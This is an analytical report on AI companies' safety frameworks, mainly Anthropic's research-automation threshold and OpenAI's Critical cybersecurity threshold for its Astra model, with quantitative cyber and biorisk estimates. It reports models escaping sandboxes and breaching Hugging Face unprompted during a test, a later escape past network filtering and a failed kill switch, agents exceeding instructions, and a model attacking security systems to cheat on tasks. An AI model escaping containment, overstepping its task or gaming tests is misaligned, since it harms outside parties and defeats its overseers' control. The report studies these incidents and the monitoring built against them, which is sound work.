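The May change shows how hard it can be to tell whether a new threshold is stricter. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 raised the required ability, since the model must be able to replace a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, but lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19. Without test results under both definitions, outsiders can't tell which threshold a model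 would cross first. JPMorgan had results from both of its VaR models in January 2012, so it could at least have adjusted its limit.

Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, whereas all staff with regular clearance received it before. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Employees are one of the few groups able to notice a misleading public version, so limiting access leaves fewer people who could catch one, even if the security reason is sound.

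### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic now considers this threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as it has ever been over an extended period without such help. The second case also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

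To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81.

The July revision dealt with a less obvious case, in which AI could be speeding up research a great deal while other sources of progress slow down, so that the overall rate stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and a constant rate would not be evidence of that. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to cross. The revision took effect on July 8, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report.

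That report found that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of overall acceleration because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models, according to ai.rud.is. The company therefore relied more on trends across models and on judgment.

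Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report than in the public one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

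METR also made a wider assessment of Anthropic's progress. Its central estimate was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Applying these figures to Anthropic's example shows how little the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters:

| Acceleration | Gain in one year |
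|---|---|
| None | 9 times |
| 1.3 | 17 times |
| 1.97 | 76 times |
| 2 (the threshold) | 81 times |
| 3 | 729 times |

Nobody could measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A company that waits for clear proof could be far past the threshold before it gets any, because the results of faster research appear only after the research is done.

Anthropic announced in its stock market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

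Acting on an expectation is a form of the buffer that Karnofsky recommends and a sensible response to slow evidence, but it makes the decision harder to check. The filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected or a date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That danger is real at this threshold, because evidence that AI speeds up research may also show rivals how to do it. Even outside evaluators depend heavily on the company. When METR (2026) assessed an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic.

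Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its program of security research, record-keeping, testing and external review. It does not require a pause, except in certain situations that depend on competitors. However, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wanted. The pause came nine months after Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can decide when to end it.

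### Did Anthropic drop a promise when it began to bind?

According to GovAI, some people lost trust in Anthropic over version 3.0 and complained that the company had let its promise to pause seem more binding than it was. The timing supports their suspicion, because Anthropic removed the promise two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out AI R&D-4, and nine months before announcing that it had met the remaining AI research threshold. That threshold initially used the same test as the old AI R&D-5, which was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Under version 2.2, a model at that level would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not defined.

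The comparison is imperfect because the old rule applied to individual models, while the November announcement concerned future ones. But the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so the company's uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 might have been enough to trigger the rule.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. According to GovAI's summary, he and Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a pause by one company might hand the lead to less careful rivals. They also said that meeting the ASL-3 standard had already taken great effort, and that nobody could yet provide the highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable states. They added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed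 a threshold, because the consequences would be so severe.

Evidence from banking supports the last argument. Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their risk more when they had more to gain from a low figure. Anthropic's behavior in November also fits the argument, because the company announced on uncertain evidence that it had met a threshold when doing so no longer required it to stop. But critics can reply that a company will admit crossing a threshold more readily when less follows from it, and that the original promise was meant to attach serious consequences to crossing one. Reducing those consequences gives outsiders better information, but it weakens the constraint.

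GovAI's researchers were at first mainly worried about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, but later became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would keep the promise, and a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. They preferred an open change to a promise that the company would not keep, and thought that Risk Reports partly made up for the loss. Still, they feared other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it released especially capable models.

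Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, made a different criticism. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five companies' frameworks in 2025, while Anthropic's promise to pause was still in place. It argued that even the stricter policies implied more understanding than anyone had. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more from it and the model may hide some of its ability. The frameworks also concentrated on known dangers. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the risk well enough, but that does not mean highly persuasive AI is safe.

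The MIRI researchers wanted companies to estimate the total risk, including unidentified dangers, and to stop if the risk exceeded the benefits. They expected the objection that any such number would be wrong, and replied that even a guess lets others see and criticize the reasoning. They also noticed that Anthropic had already dropped a 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that has not prepared to lose the revenue will find it much harder to pause.

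Risk Reports address part of this criticism by giving an overall judgment and explaining it. But the ratings are words such as "low" rather than numbers, and the August report left cyberattacks out of its main categories, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought odd. The experience of UBS supports the MIRI researchers' concern about omissions, because the bank's largest losses came from securities that its risk figure barely covered. It gives less support to their proposed remedy, because having a risk figure made UBS more confident. An estimate of unknown dangers would help only if readers treated it as a guess, and there is no record of past catastrophes that could be used to correct it.

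### What became of the four hopes

The thresholds have the best record as a forcing function. Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirement with making it develop better classifiers, which it activated on uncertain evidence. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, and nobody knows what it would have built without one. But the requirement was specific and tied to the next launch, so engineers had something definite to finish. ASL-4 could not do this because Anthropic never specified it, and the company rewrote the requirements when its models approached the higher thresholds.

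The race to the top partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Some also added classifiers for biological weapons, and lawmakers drew on the policies. Amodei attributes much of Anthropic's influence to recruitment. He says rivals took an interest in its safety practices once job candidates began to cite them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. This is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Adopting a framework is also easier than keeping to it, and companies that follow Anthropic when it adds safeguards may also follow it when it drops a promise.

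Thresholds did little to create consensus about risk, as Anthropic concluded in February. A company can act on private doubts, but they give others little reason to act. The November announcement had the same weakness because it appeared in a stock market filing without the forecasts behind it. METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier was easier to understand and came from outside the company. AP (2026) reported it the same day, and Mowshowitz wrote that it had led many people to expect faster progress. METR's estimate probably did more to inform the public than Anthropic's verdict on its own threshold, even with much of the evidence removed.

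Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary. In February it reported that they had moved slowly and that safety had made little progress at the US federal level. In October it was still preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, with a target date of January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). By October Amodei was also calling for limits on the speed of development, and in November he outlined legislation. Anthropic reached its AI research threshold before the collective safeguards it had counted on were in place.

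## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the Astra model

Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause before its models reached the highest threshold in its policy. OpenAI kept a similar promise, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to apply that promise to Astra, a model whose hacking ability might have reached the top level in OpenAI's policy. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models, which it had not placed at that level, had broken into another company's systems. The threshold led OpenAI to act on Astra before anyone was sure of the model's abilities, but it had not prevented the earlier break-in.

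### High and Critical

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed this but wanted a margin in the thresholds, because testers never draw out everything a model can do. The second version, from April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they had not affected how it applied the policy.

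A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, the levels have these consequences:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Meet either of the two conditions below |
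| During development | OpenAI must meet its High security standard, and must guard against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard, and must then have safeguards that keep the risk low during development |
| Before release | OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse | OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

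A model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker does not know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

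OpenAI gave detailed examples of adequate safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. In April 2025 it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The promise to halt was therefore a placeholder, much like Anthropic's undefined ASL-4. If a model reached Critical before the update, development would stop while the company worked out what protections the model needed.

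### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it used only internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research model did much of this. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that they did it while trying to solve the test. At the end of the month, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the breach had affected more outside organizations than OpenAI first announced.

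*OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the first escape attempts to July 9 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face to July 11. According to this secondhand account, OpenAI did not realize what had happened until the FBI called on July 18 or 19.

OpenAI's testing method made such an accident more likely. A test can't measure a model's ability if the model refuses to attempt it, so the framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirmed that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Testing a model that is skilled at hacking under these conditions is itself dangerous, even though the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model is dangerous before it can do harm.

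### From suspicion to release

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Astra had taken no part in the breach. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

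OpenAI disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause had already ended, but OpenAI's largest planned training run and much other work on Astra were still on hold.

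The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems.

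Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads the framework. It paused some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run before formally placing Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it began specifying them on August 7. But it had published no Critical standard beforehand, so outsiders had nothing to compare the new safeguards with. Under this reading, the halt can be very short because OpenAI writes the requirements that end it, and the protection it provides depends on how demanding those requirements are.

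### The evidence about Astra

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is limited evidence that it meets the first Critical condition, because the test uses known flaws and the condition concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen material about these known flaws during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

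Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well defended. It found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack let it run commands on the underlying computer, and the operating system attack gave it full control from an ordinary user's account.

These results are close to the first Critical condition but do not obviously satisfy all of it. The condition covers "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, while OpenAI's examples come from two kinds of software. Browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended programs, so a model that can break them can probably break many others, but this is an inference. OpenAI's September description of the ability was also slightly looser than the framework's. It said Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional help,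 while the framework requires success without human intervention.

This loose definition hardly matters for deciding whether Astra needs stronger protection, but a regulator comparing Astra with a rival's model would need a more exact one.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on a second judgment, about whether the safeguards worked. On its tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one answer:

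1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Refusals alone would be weak protection against a persistent attacker, even though real attempts are not independent and getting one answer does not complete an attack. OpenAI also used classifiers, looked for misuse spread across several conversations, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky.

### Did the threshold miss the July models?

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Its August and September announcements give no rating for the research model, but it can't have been Critical, because Astra was the first model to get that designation. The most serious harm so far had therefore come from models that OpenAI had rated below Critical or had not yet assessed against that threshold.

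This could reasonably be called a miss. The second Critical condition describes a model that can plan and carry out "novel" attacks on "hardened" targets when given only a general goal. The July models had the goal of doing well on a test, and they attacked a real company without being told to. If Hugging Face's systems count as hardened and the attack as novel, at least one of the models may have met the condition before OpenAI noticed, though both terms leave room for disagreement.

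The damage was also far less than what the framework defines as severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had met the High threshold, and the framework warned that a High model able to work on its own for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over other risks.

The bigger fault was probably in what the framework required at the High level. OpenAI found in later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If the company's own assessment is right, it already had adequate protections and had not applied them where it needed them. The framework required safeguards against misuse for release and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. A test that deliberately reduced the model's safeguards did not clearly fall into either category. A lower Critical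 threshold might have helped, but only if the safeguards it triggered had also covered evaluations.

The breach also showed that risk depends heavily on what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. OpenAI later built tests with hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the better hacker and ranked higher on the capability scale, but Sol behaved more dangerously in this test. This supports the complaint by Touzet and colleagues that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate.

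The zero for Astra needs caution, partly because OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests. If there were 100 independent tests, a model with a true rate of about 3% would make no attempts about one time in 20. Even a 1% rate would lead to about 100 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. OpenAI had also trained Astra with particular attention to security restrictions, so its good behavior in a simulation of the July incident may not carry over to very different situations. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

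### Separating the threshold from the breach

The breach and the Astra finding came within a month of each other, and OpenAI announced many of its responses together. Its accounts make it possible to separate most of them:

| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Breach |
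| Extended monitoring to all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Breach |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Threshold |
| Monitored all other uses of Astra with tools | Threshold |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities | Threshold |
| Held back the largest training run until August 28 | Probably both |
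| Began rewriting the framework | Both |

The breach caused the broadest interruption, a two-week pause that affected several models and much of the research infrastructure. The threshold led to narrower rules for one model. The pause is therefore poor evidence that capability thresholds can stop development, although press coverage often linked it to the threshold.

OpenAI's statements about why it added the new safeguards are not entirely consistent. On August 18 the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. The later account is more specific about the order of events and the purpose of the pause, and it fits the technical changes OpenAI described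 in August.

The breach may also have affected how OpenAI applied the threshold. The evidence about Astra on August 7 was preliminary, but OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful because its models had just attacked an outside firm. When its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, OpenAI added safeguards and tests but did not pause development. The comparison is limited because the framework did not require a halt at High. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have reacted as quickly to Astra without the breach in July.

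Even so, the threshold had an effect that the breach does not easily explain. It gave staff a named level to test for and a reason to treat Astra more strictly than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had harmed nobody. OpenAI imposed the new rules 25 days before it concluded that Astra was Critical. If the company had waited for that conclusion, it would have continued developing the model with its strongest hacking abilities under weaker controls for most of August.

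### What the response cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, meaning the computation a model uses to produce its outputs. The increase in total compute depends on how much of that total is monitored inference. If it accounted for half of the computation in a research cluster, monitoring would add about 10% to the cluster's total. OpenAI also said that the compute needed for monitoring varied substantially between tasks. It did not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

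The delays may have cost more. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Engineers had to move each kind of work into a more secure environment before it could resume, starting with safety and alignment research. Delaying Astra also postponed income from a product in heavy demand. Siddiqui reported that so many people used it after the launch that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier.

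These burdens make it more impressive that OpenAI acted on an uncertain finding, but they also explain why it chose partial measures. The framework provided for a halt at the point where the evidence would be least settled, and OpenAI took less burdensome steps instead.

### Did the pause come too late?

OpenAI had good reasons to prepare earlier. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. This was a sensible buffer, but OpenAI did not apply its strictest controls to Astra until tests suggested it might already be Critical, and by then the July models had escaped.

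OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete before the breach. It focused on internal use of the company's most advanced models and on their largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the forum account is right that the July activity went unrecognized for nine or ten days, a response within an hour would be much faster, provided the system detects the activity at all.

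It was also unclear whether OpenAI could carry out its policy. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Axios listed several senior departures, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost still more researchers without a pause. If so, pressure from employees may partly explain the pause that OpenAI attributed to its policy.

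Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She thought companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. That is a better test than the length of the pause, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had taken enough time. Freedman expected that to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. In November, California sued OpenAI over the breach.

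### The September pause

The stronger safeguards did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

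The reason for the pause was unclear to outsiders at first. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In its incident report, OpenAI linked the pause to the September escape. The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again.

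OpenAI paused because a particular safeguard had failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. Such a failure is easier to establish than whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems. A company can also learn from an incident, but not from a capability test, that its containment is weaker than it believed. In this respect, an incident resembles an exception in a bank's backtest. But a bank expects a few exceptions each year and can absorb the losses, whereas a company that waits for an incident has to hope that the first one is small. The company also has to notice the incident, which apparently took OpenAI more than a week in July.

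OpenAI has since changed the environment in which it trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These protections apply during research, when a model's capabilities may still be unknown.

### Rewriting the framework

In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold,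 but it began the rewrite when a model might already have reached it.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI applied at least part of its old rule before rewriting it. It will be easier to judge whether the rewrite weakens the rule if OpenAI publishes what each version would have required for Astra. The measures OpenAI took in August and September were stricter than before in most respects, but a new framework could still omit the promise to halt, the part OpenAI found hardest to apply literally.

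One direction for the new approach is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

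Under a capability threshold, the strongest protections apply only after somebody finds that a model is dangerous. A safety case requires the people who want to run the model to explain why the run is safe, whatever the model's rating. Before the July tests, they would have had to explain why the sandbox could contain two models that were skilled at hacking and had reduced safeguards. A good reviewer might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed. However, OpenAI's September guidelines concern training, and the July breach happened during an evaluation, so the requirement would have to cover evaluations too.

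It is also easier to justify too much risk with a safety case than with a threshold. Outsiders can at least ask whether a model has crossed a published threshold, but a safety case may be long and rely on confidential evidence. If OpenAI writes the case, reviews it and decides when the risk is acceptable, the review could fail as JPMorgan's did in January 2012, when people waiting for approval pressed for a quick answer. Even a careful safety case can omit the most important danger if its writers didn't think of it.

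A company also can't write a full safety case for every small experiment, so it still needs a rule for deciding which models require one. OpenAI already uses capability this way in its monitoring rules for training and evaluations, which apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That cutoff is much lower than Critical and would have covered both models that attacked Hugging Face.

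## Numerical estimates of biological and cyber risk from AI

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely someone is to cause a disaster with it. A few research groups have tried to estimate that likelihood for biological and cyber attacks, along with the harm that would follow. Their estimates are the closest AI counterpart to Value-at-Risk.

### Building an estimate

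The most detailed cyber estimates come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they calculated

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

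This is the formula that Anterola and colleagues use, with the number of attempts split into two parts. Murray and colleagues calculated the chance of success by dividing each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. An attack fails if any step fails, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success, each of which assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step.

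They first estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. Then they asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular problem from one of two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench 40 real software flaws. Once experts have answered for several levels of difficulty, anyone can convert a new model's test results into an estimate of harm. SaferAI had tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linking one test to one part of a risk model.

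In one of the nine attacks, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. The table gives the estimates for this attack without AI. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the last row is the product of each column.

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
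| Enter the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Move to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| All nine steps | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

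The high and low estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of 4.5, but the high result for the whole chain is almost 390 times the low one. If the errors are independent, guesses that are too high partly offset those that are too low, and the 90% range for the chain shrinks to roughly a factor of 12. The errors do not offset each other if a single mistake, such as overrating small companies' defenses, affects every step. Banks have the same difficulty when they add up risks across trading desks without knowing how closely the desks' losses move together.

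Murray and colleagues assumed that about ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected harm without AI is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The number of groups is the least certain input, with a range from one to 40. To combine all the ranges for attackers who do use AI, Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation:

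| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves everything in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The two rows of the table are comparable, and the most likely harm roughly doubles from the first to the second. The second row is probably the better guide to attackers using the best models of late 2026, since Astra has found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. The closeness of the $102 million and $103 million figures does not mean that AI made no difference, because the first comes from simple multiplication and the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

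### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom gave estimates for the ransomware attack. They answered separately, discussed their reasons, and answered again. The attack required 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight attacks. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

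Both the human and simulated panels assessed the ransomware attack. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together could make the human panel's figure for the increase in harm from AI more than ten times the simulated panel's. The dollar figures in the second table come from the simulated panel, so they may be much too low.

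The simulated experts' answers also implied, oddly, that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm in two of the nine attacks. Murray and colleagues suspected that this was partly an artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the highest values and lowered the average. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

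Researchers are still interested in simulated experts because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, and their time is expensive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that nobody had properly validated the approach, but were encouraged by studies in which simulated and human estimates were highly correlated. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate such panels before anyone relies on them in a risk model. Correlation alone is a weak test, because a simulated panel that always gave a tenth of the human figure would be perfectly correlated with it but useless for checking whether a risk exceeds a limit.

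Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers can use a model's full abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. Their method cannot account for an entirely new kind of attack, which OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to catch. It also does not cover the breach of Hugging Face, which had no human attacker, because the formula gives zero harm when there are zero attackers.

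### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

There are no statistics on AI-assisted epidemics, so biological estimates depend even more on judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities would change it. These are the median answers from the experts:

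| Condition | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent jailbreaks and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, an annual chance of 0.3% would mean 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% would mean 1,500. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards prevent 850 expected deaths a year. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, preventing 85 expected deaths a year would justify considerable spending on screening. The survey is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on screening than for establishing whether the risk is 0.3%.

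Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports both the forecasts and this result.

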